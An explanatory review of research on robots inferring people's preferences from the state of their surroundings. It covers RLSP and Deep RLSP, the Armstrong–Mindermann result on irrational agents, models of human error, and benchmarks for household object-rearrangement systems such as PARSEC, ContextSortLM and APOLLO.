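Shah argues that learning from the state of the world is particularly useful for finding out what not to do. Collecting feedback on everything that people forget to mention would be tedious, and a room they have lived in for years already contains much of this information.

Shah doesn't recommend building a powerful AI system that simply maximises the inferred reward. Such a system might find ways to score well that nobody wanted. Without a good model of Alice's mistakes, it would also take them for things she wanted, so it couldn't do much better than she does. In Shah's dissertation, the robot instead tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. It forms its initial beliefs about that reward from the state of the world, then updates them as the two interact. For example, if Alice says the moving boxes are going tomorrow, the robot can stop guarding them.

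In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked what part of such a system would prevent a catastrophe, which is a main aim of impact penalties. Shah replied that RLSP isn't meant to do this, and that the paper's contribution was observing that the world contains information about what people care about. It might help an AI system learn ordinary norms, but Shah didn't have a full explanation of how it would make AI safe.

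The same reader asked whether it would be better to give recording devices to many people and apply inverse reinforcement learning to months or years of their behaviour. Shah thought it probably would, because a year of recordings contains far more data than one look at a room at the end of the year. RLSP is also more fragile, since small errors in the dynamics or the features can lead to large errors in the reward. The reader suggested that a fairer comparison would give both methods the same budget, since assuming a longer past in RLSP takes far fewer resources than recording another year. Shah expected neither method to work well but still thought recordings would work better, though RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise because it favours leaving things as they are.

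Shah is probably right about the quantity of data, but recordings have drawbacks that the exchange did not cover. They can begin only after people agree to wear the devices, so they can't show why a family rearranged its kitchen five years ago. They would also capture a lot that people would rather keep private. A robot working in the kitchen has to look at it anyway, so learning from how the room is arranged would require no extra recording.

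### Choosing a room from a catalogue

Jeon and colleagues placed RLSP within reward-rational choice, their general framework for learning rewards. They treat everything a person does as a choice among options, even when nobody has listed them. To interpret a new kind of behaviour, a researcher specifies the set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into a course of behaviour that a reward function can score.

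Switching a robot off is a simple example. The person can press the off button, which stops the robot where it is, or do nothing, which lets it carry on. If she presses the button, the robot can infer that she thought stopping would be better.

For the state of the world, the options are all the states the room could have been in. It is as if Alice had picked her room from a catalogue. Each room translates into all the paths she could have taken that end in it, with every path counted equally. She chooses room s with probability

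P(s | r) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the paths that end in s)

Jeon and colleagues note that this formula is almost the same as RLSP's, but the difference can matter a lot. RLSP calculates how likely each path is and then adds up the probabilities, so paths that Alice would never take count for almost nothing. The catalogue version averages the rewards first, so those paths count as much as sensible ones.

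Suppose Alice dislikes broken vases, and let β = 1. She can take one of three paths, with invented values. A sensible path that leaves the vase intact is worth 0 points, a ridiculous detour that also leaves it intact is worth −10, and a path that breaks it is worth −2.

- In RLSP, the intact room scores exp(0) + exp(−10) ≈ 1.00 and the broken one exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, so the vase survives with probability 88%.
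- In the catalogue version, the intact room scores exp(−5) ≈ 0.007 and the broken one still scores 0.14, so the vase survives with probability 5%.

The catalogue version predicts that a woman who dislikes broken vases will almost certainly have a broken vase. In a larger world, ridiculous paths would lead to both rooms, and their effects would partly cancel out. But RLSP's formula is the safer of the two.

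The framework's main advantage is that it can combine different kinds of evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. It could then treat Alice's room, her order and any later corrections as evidence of one underlying reward, which is more principled than adding an inferred reward to a specified one and adjusting λ. Jeon and colleagues combined specified rewards, physical improvements to the robot's movements and comparisons in their case study, but they didn't include the state of the world.

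### Few direct successors

Researchers still use reward-rational choice, but mostly without inferring people's wishes from the state of a room. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, but not the state of the world. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also leaves out the state of the world, and applies reward-rational choice to demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off.

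Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, list the initial state among the kinds of feedback that researchers have explored only in isolation. They also explain that the framework is hard to use because it treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours, and a realistic task has far too many to consider. Their method, LEOPARD, ranks only behaviour that the system has observed. It beat other ways of combining demonstrations and preferences on four simulated tasks. Adapting it to learn from a room would be difficult, because the system didn't observe the behaviour that produced the room.

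Almost nobody seems to have used RLSP itself recently. Papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite it tend to do so in passing, and none seems to run the algorithm. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) mentions it in one sentence, which wrongly describes it as inferring preferences from the design of a reward function.

Tulli and colleagues solve a similar problem by asking the person questions. In their example, a tourist going to an art museum expects to walk past certain landmarks on the way. She doesn't mention them because she doesn't know about the metro and thinks every route passes them. The system works out which places she might think unavoidable, then asks about as few of them as possible. On the largest grids, it needed about three questions in most of the test worlds, compared with nearly 12 for a system that asked about everything.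 So far, the questions have been answered by simulated people who always know what they want.

Impact penalties have had more successors than RLSP, but they share one of its difficulties. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that these penalties require the system to observe the state of its environment, which an advanced agent can't fully do in an open-ended environment. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) adds that researchers have studied unwanted changes by language-model agents mostly when testing the agents, and less when training them.

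General knowledge from language models has largely replaced simulation of the past. In *AURA* (2026), an agent estimates the gap between what a user literally asked for and what she probably needs, then decides which hidden facts about her surroundings to look up. It doesn't need a list of states or a formula for Alice's choices. But its reasoning is harder to inspect than RLSP's weights, and nobody can work out in advance what it will conclude from an intact vase.

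Such agents can also look at a setting without considering how it got that way. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test scenarios, a user wants to share a podcast with a colleague, with one earbud each. The agent has to discover that the phone plays different sound in each ear and switch it to mono. It also has to centre the volume balance, which is set well to the right, so that both people can hear. In the sample run, the agent describes the balance as "skewed" and corrects it.

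Phones don't normally come with the balance set to one side, so the user may well have moved it herself, perhaps because she hears better with one ear. The test requires the agent to centre the balance but doesn't require it to restore the old setting afterwards, though Sirdeshmukh and Wetter say a common mistake in other runs was failing to check whether a change should be temporary. An agent that reasoned about the past as RLSP does would have a reason to restore the setting when the podcast ended.

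## Simulating the past without hand-written features

To run RLSP, someone has to list every possible state of the world and choose the features that Alice might care about. In 2021 Lindner and Shah designed Deep RLSP to avoid both steps. It samples a few hundred plausible pasts instead of summing over all of them, and it learns its own features. They tested it mainly on simulated bodies that run, hop and balance. The positions and speeds of these bodies vary continuously, so nobody could list all their states.

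### Backwards and then forwards

A program can simulate the future by alternating between a policy, which chooses an action, and a dynamics model, which predicts the resulting state. Deep RLSP simulates the past by reversing both. An inverse policy estimates the action that led to the current state, and an inverse dynamics model estimates the state before that action. If there is a wet mug on the draining rack, the inverse policy might estimate that Alice just put it down, and the inverse dynamics model would then return a state in which the mug is still in her hand. Repeating these two steps takes the simulation further into the past.

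Both models are neural networks. The inverse dynamics model can learn from a body moving at random in a simulator, so it needs no human data. The inverse policy is harder to train because what Alice probably did depends on what she wants, which the system is still inferring. The system starts with a guess about her reward, trains an ordinary policy to act on that guess, and trains the inverse policy on the resulting behaviour. When the guess changes, the system updates both policies.

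Each change to the guess takes three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state, and add up the features met along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from the earliest state reached, with Alice acting on the current guess, and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the forward totals from the backward totals, and move the weights in that direction.

Suppose the system observes an intact vase, but its current estimate is that Alice likes broken ones, with a weight of +0.5. It simulates ten steps backwards. Broken vases don't mend, so the vase is intact in all 11 states of every simulated past, and the backward total for broken vases is 0. The forward simulations start from the same places, but they don't have to end with an intact vase, and an Alice who likes broken vases soon smashes it. If she does so on the fourth step, the vase is broken in the last seven states, so the forward total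 is 7 and the difference is −7. With Lindner and Shah's step size of 0.01, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43. In later rounds the simulated Alice breaks fewer vases, so the difference shrinks. The weights stop changing when Alice's simulated behaviour under the current estimate matches what she must have done.

Deep RLSP leaves out RLSP's correction for luck because the correction averages to zero and takes a lot of computation. But that average is over everything that might have happened, and the backward simulations include only pasts that end in the observed state. If Alice is careless and her vase survived by luck, all of those pasts include that luck. This hardly matters in the simulators, where chance plays almost no part, but it could matter where chance plays a larger part, such as in a house with a cat.

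The simulated pasts also have to be short, because errors in the inverse models build up. Lindner and Shah began with one step and worked up to ten, but got worse results when they tried 30. Ten steps can cover part of a jump, but most of what shapes a home happened much earlier.

The inverse models also ignore where the person started. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, the flight she took probably depends on whether she began in New York or Tokyo, but Deep RLSP doesn't use that information. In principle, it could infer a past in which nothing happened. That did not occur with the moving bodies, but it seems a greater risk in a room, where most objects stay still most of the time.

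### A pendulum, a cheetah and a hopper

For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the real reward and took a single state from its behaviour. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from that state. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the real one.

They compared this with a much simpler rule that ignores the past and rewards the body for staying similar to the observed state. They also tried GAIL, an established imitation method, giving it the observed state, the action taken there and the state that followed. The scores are averages over three runs.

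| Task | Policy that supplied the state | Deep RLSP | Staying similar | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper moving forward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The average pendulum score of 303 is misleading. Its standard error is 299, which is possible with three runs only if one scored about 900 and the others scored almost nothing. The results from 10 and 50 states have the same pattern, so Deep RLSP seems to have balanced the pendulum in about one run out of three. The researchers also added examples from an expert policy, because a pendulum moved at random falls too quickly for the inverse dynamics model to learn what a balanced one looks like.

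On the cheetah running backward, the similarity rule scored nearly as high as the policy that supplied the state and more than twice as high as Deep RLSP. A state in these simulators includes speeds as well as positions, so a single state from a running cheetah shows how fast and in which direction it is moving, and staying similar to that state means continuing to run.

The hopper scores come from a version of the task that penalises falling. In the standard version, where a fall ends the run, Deep RLSP scored 68 and GAIL scored 991, because GAIL's hopper stood still or fell over slowly. Adding the penalty was reasonable, but the researchers did so after seeing the results and noticing in the videos that Deep RLSP's hopper did hop.

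Lindner and Shah also tried two skills for which no reward existed: a cheetah moving slowly forward on its front leg, and a cheetah making big leaps. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the leg and move slowly forward, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. Leaping took more states. The cheetah hopped erratically with one, made slightly bigger jumps with ten, and came fairly close to the original leaps with 50. Lindner and Shah suggest that the balancing state was more informative because the cheetah's low speed ruled out a flip, so it was probably balancing on purpose, whereas a cheetah in mid-air could be making several kinds of jump.

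The similarity rule produced nothing like either skill, though the researchers judged this by watching videos because their attempt to measure the resemblance was inconclusive. The inferred rewards were also less reliable than they looked in the videos. When the researchers trained a policy on them for longer, the leaping cheetah jumped very erratically and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. Deep RLSP had learned enough to imitate the skills roughly, but it had not learned a reward that a system could safely maximize.

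### When the past adds something

Copying the observed state works well for running, where one state contains everything that matters, but badly when a person has used something up to get what she wanted. In the battery world from the earlier RLSP experiments, Alice has put one of her two batteries in the toy train. An agent following the similarity rule tries to keep the remaining battery, because the observed state contains one. Deep RLSP simulates Alice putting the first battery in the train, and so learns to use the second.

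The similarity rule also has trouble with the apple world. Alice is standing in one spot when the robot arrives, so the rule rewards the robot for standing there too. As a result, the robot picks some apples but avoids the farthest tree. Deep RLSP picks apples without avoiding that tree, because it can treat Alice's position as just a step in her work.

Lindner and Shah had to go back to hand-written features for these gridworlds. A door in a gridworld is just a location, and nothing in random movements would lead a system to single it out.

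In the cheetah experiments, the system could reuse the policy it had inferred because the same kind of body had produced the evidence. Lindner and Shah point out that a real household robot would have to translate a person's behaviour into its own. For example, if it infers that Alice stood on a chair to dust the lampshade, it should probably not copy her by standing on the chair.

### The perfect explanation for any room

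A single state contains too little information for the system to learn an arbitrary reward function and discover for itself which features matter. As with RLSP, the best explanation would be that Alice wanted exactly the room she left, with a reward of 1 for that room and 0 for every other. This degenerate reward can't help a robot choose between breaking a vase and moving a mug, since either would change the room and reduce the reward to 0.

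Deep RLSP avoids this by learning the features separately, before it uses the observed state. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to describe each state of the simulated body with 30 numbers and to reconstruct the state from them. These numbers become the features. The system then has to explain the observed state using only 30 weights.

The training keeps features that help reconstruct the state, regardless of what people value, so in a real room the wallpaper's pattern might get more of the 30 numbers than a hairline crack in the vase. The designer no longer has to write the list of features, but has no guarantee that the learned list includes what Alice cares about.

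### Three explanations of Bob's floor

Even with perfect features, a room can be consistent with opposite wishes. Lindner and Shah give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess would be just as likely if he didn't mind it, so a robot could hardly infer how clean he would ideally like the room.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this problem is much more general. It divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's wishes into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions.

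Suppose that every evening Bob can either put his clothes away or drop them on the floor, and he always drops them. Three pairs of planner and reward would each produce exactly this behaviour, and exactly the same room:

| Bob's planner | Bob's reward | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| He always does what he likes best | Mess +1, tidiness 0 | Leave the clothes |
| He always does what he likes least | Mess −1, tidiness 0 | Put them away |
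| He drops his clothes whatever he likes | Mess 0, tidiness 0 | Either |

Watching Bob for longer would not rule any of them out. If he tidies up on Sundays, when he has time, the pair in the top row needs only a small change to fit, which is that he likes mess from Monday to Saturday and tidiness on Sunday. The other two can change in the same way. Most people would see the Sunday tidying as good evidence that Bob prefers a tidy room, but they are assuming that people with free time usually do what they want.

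The proof is short. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and does what Bob does, so every reward function is consistent with his behaviour. This holds even though Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know in advance how Bob would act in every possible situation, which is far more than a robot that sees only his floor knows. They add that whatever the robot then does, there is a possible reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

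### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Nobody seriously thinks that Bob always does what he likes least. Scientists often reject strange explanations when simpler ones fit equally well, and the natural response is to reject this one for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

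One sensible explanation of Bob's behaviour might be that he prefers a tidy room but puts off chores when he is tired. A program containing this explanation can compute his behaviour, so a program that only produces the behaviour need not be much longer. Each pair in the table requires only that second program and a line or two of extra code, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation also produces the same behaviour, and adds little more than two minus signs.

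The sensible explanation is probably longer than the pairs in the table, because it has to identify which of Bob's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but do not prove it. The mirror image doesn't depend on this claim, and is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to choose between a wish and its opposite.

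They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about each other's wishes. RLSP and Deep RLSP make one such assumption, that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. This excludes the perverse planner in the table, but also a Bob who wants to tidy up and regularly fails to.

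### Building in human mistakes

One reply is to describe the mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A simple version divides the reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. A person with this bias chooses $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

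In one example, a woman sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She had walked away from a nearer branch of the same shop, so a preference for doughnuts doesn't explain her route. The model infers that she either acts very erratically or preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Even when someone chooses doughnuts on two occasions out of three, the model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts.

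Some people anticipate their own weakness, and this can leave traces in their surroundings. A man might keep his chocolate in a locked box in the shed to stop himself from eating too much of it. A robot that models him as merely inefficient would move the chocolate to the kitchen to make it easier to reach.

People also make mistakes because they are still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated a person learning her way around a small grid while an observer tried to identify her reward function from 25 candidates. The observer initially gave the correct one a probability of 4%. If it wrongly assumed that her behaviour was not changing, that probability was barely higher after 181 demonstrations. If it knew she was learning but was somewhat wrong about how, the probability could still reach 20% or more. Similarly, a robot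 should be careful about inferring Alice's preferences from a kitchen she arranged on the day she moved in.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves limits on what an observer can infer from watching someone who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, it can identify the option she prefers, but not how she ranks the rest. For example, if Alice hangs her coat on the same hook every day, she may dislike all the other hooks or be equally happy with any of them. A robot that has watched her would have no basis for choosing another hook if that one broke. An observer can infer more if the learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, because how often Alice uses each of the other hooks then shows how she ranks them.

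### Small errors in the assumptions

Even when an observer knows how a person plans, some ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't identify a reward without further structure. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the dynamics are fixed, and apart from events that never happen, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds bonuses that later penalties always cancel, such as a point for entering the kitchen and a loss of one point for leaving it. These changes add the same total whatever Alice does, so her behaviour doesn't change.

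This is harmless while Alice stays in the same house, but it can cause trouble if the robot applies what it learned somewhere with different dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the standard models of human choice can't guarantee good behaviour after such a move. They also found that a tiny error about the dynamics or how much a person discounts the future can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. These worst-case results show that an observer would badly misjudge some reward functions, not that it would misjudge most of them.

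Other errors matter less. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an observer who misjudges how reliably a person chooses. If Alice is half as reliable as the robot thinks, the robot infers weights that are half their true size but in the right proportions, so it would still rank vases and carpets correctly. It could go wrong when adding these weights to the reward for an order, because Alice's wishes would count for too little.

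An observer with a wrong model of how a person chooses may get no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method still produces a well-defined reward when the person doesn't choose in the way it assumes, but that reward may not be the person's own. A robot could compute a precise weight for clothes on Bob's floor and still be wrong about whether he likes them there.

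### Evidence from outside Bob's behaviour

We could ask Bob what he wants, which helps because we assume that people usually tell the truth about such things. We need that assumption because, in the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, his answer is just another action, and a Bob who always does what he likes least would also give the wrong answer. The assumption is reasonable and much easier to defend than a complete theory of why Bob drops his clothes.

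An observer could also infer someone's goals from how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is playing so confidently that he may have a better one. She stays in the game. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to enjoy a big win. If she calculated from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money, but if she stayed in because she judged from his manner that she would probably lose, she wants him to win. To distinguish these cases, the observer must be able to tell which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent his manner.

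Language models are a more practical source of assumptions. People have written a great deal about messy rooms, tiredness and good intentions, so a model trained on that writing can probably explain Bob's floor much as his friends would. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. The model also draws on human judgments about behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought were missing.

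Several systems already use language in related ways. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's instruction to identify which parts of a scene matter, so that the robot can ignore the rest. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model writes an initial reward that the system then corrects. On one set of robot tasks, this initial reward was the best of three. On a walking task, the initial reward used sensible terms (speed, posture and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still.

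A language model can also fill a gap in the evidence without anyone noticing. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a simulated gripper that never touched the wall in 780 recorded steps, so the recordings were equally consistent with a wall that blocks the gripper and one that sends it round to the other side. After the system had refined its model on the recordings, eight of ten runs had the right rule, but the researchers caution that the language model may have favoured that rule from the start. Letting the system try the task itself didn't reliably help. Three runs that began this stage with a correct model picked up the wrong rule, and only one of them had a correct model again by the end. The same could happen when a language model infers what Bob wants, and that guess would be harder to check than one about a wall.

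The judgments people share also have limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model may apply one culture's assumptions to someone from another. Even a good general assumption can be wrong about a particular person. Suppose the robot finds unopened storage boxes under Bob's clothes. A language model would probably infer that he has been meaning to tidy up, because that is why most people buy storage boxes, but his mother may have bought them.

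## Household robots that learn where things go

Putting away household items is the most developed practical use of inferring people's wishes from their surroundings. A robot adding groceries to a partly filled fridge only has to put each item where this household would put it, without settling whether Bob likes having clothes on his floor. If the jam and the mustard are in the door, the new jar of pickles probably goes there too.

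The robot can work out where an item goes from how the user arranged things in the past and from what is on the shelves now. Past arrangements may suggest a shelf that is now full of something else, and the current contents are little help if the fridge is nearly empty. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) point out in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* that most earlier systems used only one of these kinds of evidence.

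Many tidying robots have used a single standard of tidiness for everyone. In 2016 Nichola Abdo and colleagues instead used collaborative filtering, the method that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes. If someone keeps tea with coffee, for example, the system can use information about where other people who do so keep their sugar. ConSOR (2023) relied only on what was already on the shelves. TidyBot (2023) gave a language model a few examples of where a user puts things, and the model turned them into rules, such as putting shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used past examples to learn how someone fills a fridge, checked what would fit around its current contents, and had the robot ask questions when several preferences could explain the examples.

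### 432 arrangements from 72 people

To compare such systems, Ramachandruni and Chernova built a benchmark called PARSEC. They hired online workers to arrange household objects in pictures of 15 environments, which were kitchen pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers and display shelves. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one environment. After removing three people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 432 arrangements by 72 users, involving 93 kinds of object.

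They turned these into about 110,000 test examples. In each one, the system gets five of a user's arrangements and part of the sixth, and has to put the missing objects where the user put them. Removing different objects from the same arrangement produces many examples, but they reflect the habits of only 72 people.

Those habits were looser than earlier researchers assumed when they invented users with fixed rules. In one fridge, the real users were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than two invented users were. One user in the paper's illustration puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times. In the arrangement the robot has to complete, the jar belongs beside the bread, because the user wants sandwich ingredients and snacks together. A robot that had learned one fixed shelf for peanut butter would misplace it.

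### A record with several right answers

Ramachandruni and Chernova designed their own system, ContextSortLM, to cope with such flexibility. It uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model writes a set of rules for each past arrangement.
2. It merges these into one structured record, which puts most weight on which objects go together and can list several acceptable places for the same object.
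3. The system rewrites the current contents of the shelves as a series of commands in a programming language, such as one that puts the bread on the bottom-left shelf. The model reads the record and the commands, then continues the series with commands for the new objects.

Simply joining the rules from step 1 could produce contradictions, such as one rule that puts the peanut butter on the top shelf and another that puts it on the bottom. A prose summary tends to lose such details. The record can keep both shelves as possibilities, and the model can then use the position of the bread to help choose between them.

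The table shows the proportion of objects that each system put exactly where the user had put them. For the two systems that needed training on PARSEC's data, ConSOR and collaborative filtering, the researchers excluded the type of environment being tested from the training data.

| System | Evidence | Stack of identical shelves | Grid of identical shelves | Mixed surfaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
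| ContextSortLM | Past and current | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without questions | Past and current | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot with one past arrangement | Past | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Current | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative filtering | Past | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The two systems that combined past and current evidence did best, and Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that combining them helps. That is plausible, but the systems also differed in other ways. TidyBot was given one past arrangement while ContextSortLM was given five, and ConSOR has no language model to supply general knowledge about kitchens. A version of collaborative filtering that also used both kinds of evidence scored only 0.23, even in environments it had trained on. Running ContextSortLM with and without the current scene would isolate the gain much better.

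A score of 0.59 may also understate what the system has learned, because the scoring counts every place as wrong except the one the user chose that time. Suppose a user has one fixed place for half of her objects and picks at random between two shelves for the rest. A system that had learned these habits perfectly would score only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. The language-model systems also ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model might do better.

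### Right group, wrong shelf

Ramachandruni and Chernova counted errors in two ways. The first counts the objects someone would have to move to match the user's arrangement exactly. The second counts only the moves needed to put the right objects together, regardless of which shelf they are on. When the shelves were empty or nearly so, the second count was lower for every system, because the systems were better at grouping mugs together than at choosing a shelf for them. The two counts converged as the shelves filled up, since a mug could then only be placed with other objects.

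ContextSortLM had the lowest average error on both sparse and crowded shelves, but its results on crowded ones varied widely. It sometimes relied too heavily on its record of past preferences and put unlike things together.

The researchers also hired 108 people to judge 36 examples on which four of the systems had given different answers. Each rater studied a user's past arrangements, then marked any prediction that perfectly matched the user's preferences. On mixed surfaces, 61% of raters approved of ContextSortLM's answer and 7% approved of APRICOT's. APRICOT was slightly ahead on stacks of identical shelves (45% to 41%) and on grids (43% to 38%). It tends to put too many similar objects together, which probably matters less when the shelves are alike than when one of the surfaces is a vegetable drawer. Raters accepted most variations, but they objected to irrelevant objects in places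 with a special purpose or within easy reach.

These judgments came from strangers, who had to infer the user's preferences from the same arrangements the systems had seen. Some of those who rejected all four answers wrote that the preferences were unclear. The ratings therefore show whether other people find the systems' conclusions reasonable, but the user might still disagree with both the systems and the raters.

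### Four reasons for putting a mug by the kettle

A list of acceptable shelves applies to one pantry. If its owner moves house, the shelves will be different, but her reasons for choosing them may be the same. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, proposed four such reasons:

- Practicality: the object fits naturally into that part of the room.
- Habit: people keep the things they use often within easy reach.
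- Similarity: things that people use together, or for similar purposes, go together.
- Convention: most people would expect to find the object there.

The researchers asked 63 people to drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room, participants arranged one set from scratch and improved one existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction with the result and their agreement with 12 statements, three for each reason.

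The statements fell roughly into the four expected groups, which accounted for 61% of the variation in people's answers. Participants who rated practicality or similarity one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being in a higher satisfaction band. The odds were 1.9 times as high for habit and 1.6 times as high for convention, though convention may have had no effect (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.90). Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use convention mainly to rule places out, such as the counter for food that would spoil there, and then choose among the remaining places for other reasons.

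Participants' layouts had little in common. The researchers compared each pair of layouts by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of distinct placements in the two combined. The average was 0.27, which means that two people arranging the same ten objects would agree on about four. Agreement was a little higher in kitchens (0.33) than in living rooms (0.22), perhaps because a stove or a sink leaves less room for personal preference. A robot that applied one standard to everyone would therefore misplace many people's belongings.

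Fashae and colleagues then built a planner that gives each reason a weight taken from a person's questionnaire and searches for the layout with the highest total score. They tried it on four participants, using data from the first task to predict the second. On average, it put 68% of objects where the participant had, with a range of 40% to 90%. It did better in the kitchen than in the living room, where it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both participants.

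This doesn't show whether knowing the reasons helps a robot in a new home, because the planner worked in the same rooms. One of its four scores rewards putting each object near a location learned from the first task, so it may have succeeded partly by remembering places. A better test would take a person's weights from the kitchen, use them to predict how she arranges her living room, and check whether they work better than equal weights or somebody else's.

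In principle, knowing why a person keeps something in a certain place should help a robot more in a new home than knowing only the place. Suppose a woman keeps her painkillers on the top shelf. If she does so because she has a toddler, a low locked cupboard would suit her equally well in her next home. If she does so because she seldom takes them, the back of any shelf would do. A robot that wrongly assumed the second reason might put the painkillers within the child's reach. But the top shelf looks the same in both cases, and Fashae and colleagues learned people's reasons by asking them, not by looking at their shelves.

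### Objects that belong somewhere else

Some objects don't belong in the cupboard at all. PARSEC's workers could leave out anything they thought irrelevant, but the benchmark tests only where a system puts the objects the workers included. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, added the option of leaving an object unplaced, which they call abstention.

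Their system, APOLLO, starts with a small model trained only on one user's past arrangements in one environment. The model assigns a probability to each surface, treating "unplaced" as one more surface. If the two most likely options are nearly tied, APOLLO has a language model decide, using ContextSortLM's prompts. On PARSEC, it did this when the top two probabilities differed by less than 0.15, as 0.46 and 0.38 do.

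APOLLO placed 61% of PARSEC's objects correctly, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM, and used the language model for only 23% of them. Collin and Ayub chose the 0.15 threshold by trying several on saved predictions. If those predictions came from the test examples, the choice of threshold may account for some of the two-point gain. The small model's result is more striking, because it also reached 59% by itself. It runs on an ordinary processor and has no information about kitchens beyond what one person did in five arrangements, yet it matched a system built on GPT-4. A user's own traces can evidently make up for a lot of missing general knowledge.

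To test abstention, Collin and Ayub had a language model play 30 users of ten types, including an "exclusionist", who omits most objects, and a "cluttercore" user, who displays nearly everything. The simulated users produced 900 arrangements in 150 rooms that each had several pieces of furniture.

| System | Objects the user placed | Objects the user left out | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
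| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Consulting the language model made APOLLO better than the small model at choosing places but worse at leaving things alone, for an overall gain of only 0.01. The users were invented, and the researchers removed many of the left-out objects to balance the data, so these scores don't measure how well any of the systems would judge what a real person wants left alone.

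Abstention also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, because APOLLO leaves an object unplaced when it predicts that the user would do the same. When its prediction is uncertain, it queries the language model and acts on the answer. A cautious household robot would also need the option of leaving an object alone when uncertain. For example, if it can't tell whether an envelope on the counter is rubbish or a tax bill, it should leave the envelope there.

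### What a question adds

A robot that is unsure could also ask the user. Wang and colleagues tested how much asking helps beyond observation in 100 simulated fridge tasks, each with two demonstrations of how a user puts food away. A system that only summarised the demonstrations identified the user's preference in 35% of cases. APRICOT asked an average of 2.15 yes-or-no questions and identified it in 58%.

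APRICOT uses a language model to generate five different candidate preferences that fit both demonstrations. It then picks the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Five equally likely candidates amount to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If two of them imply "yes" and three imply "no", a reliable answer removes 0.97 bits on average. A question that separates one candidate from the other four removes 0.72 bits on average, so APRICOT would ask the first question. It stops asking questions once it has a plan that would work nearly as well as any other under the candidates that remain likely.

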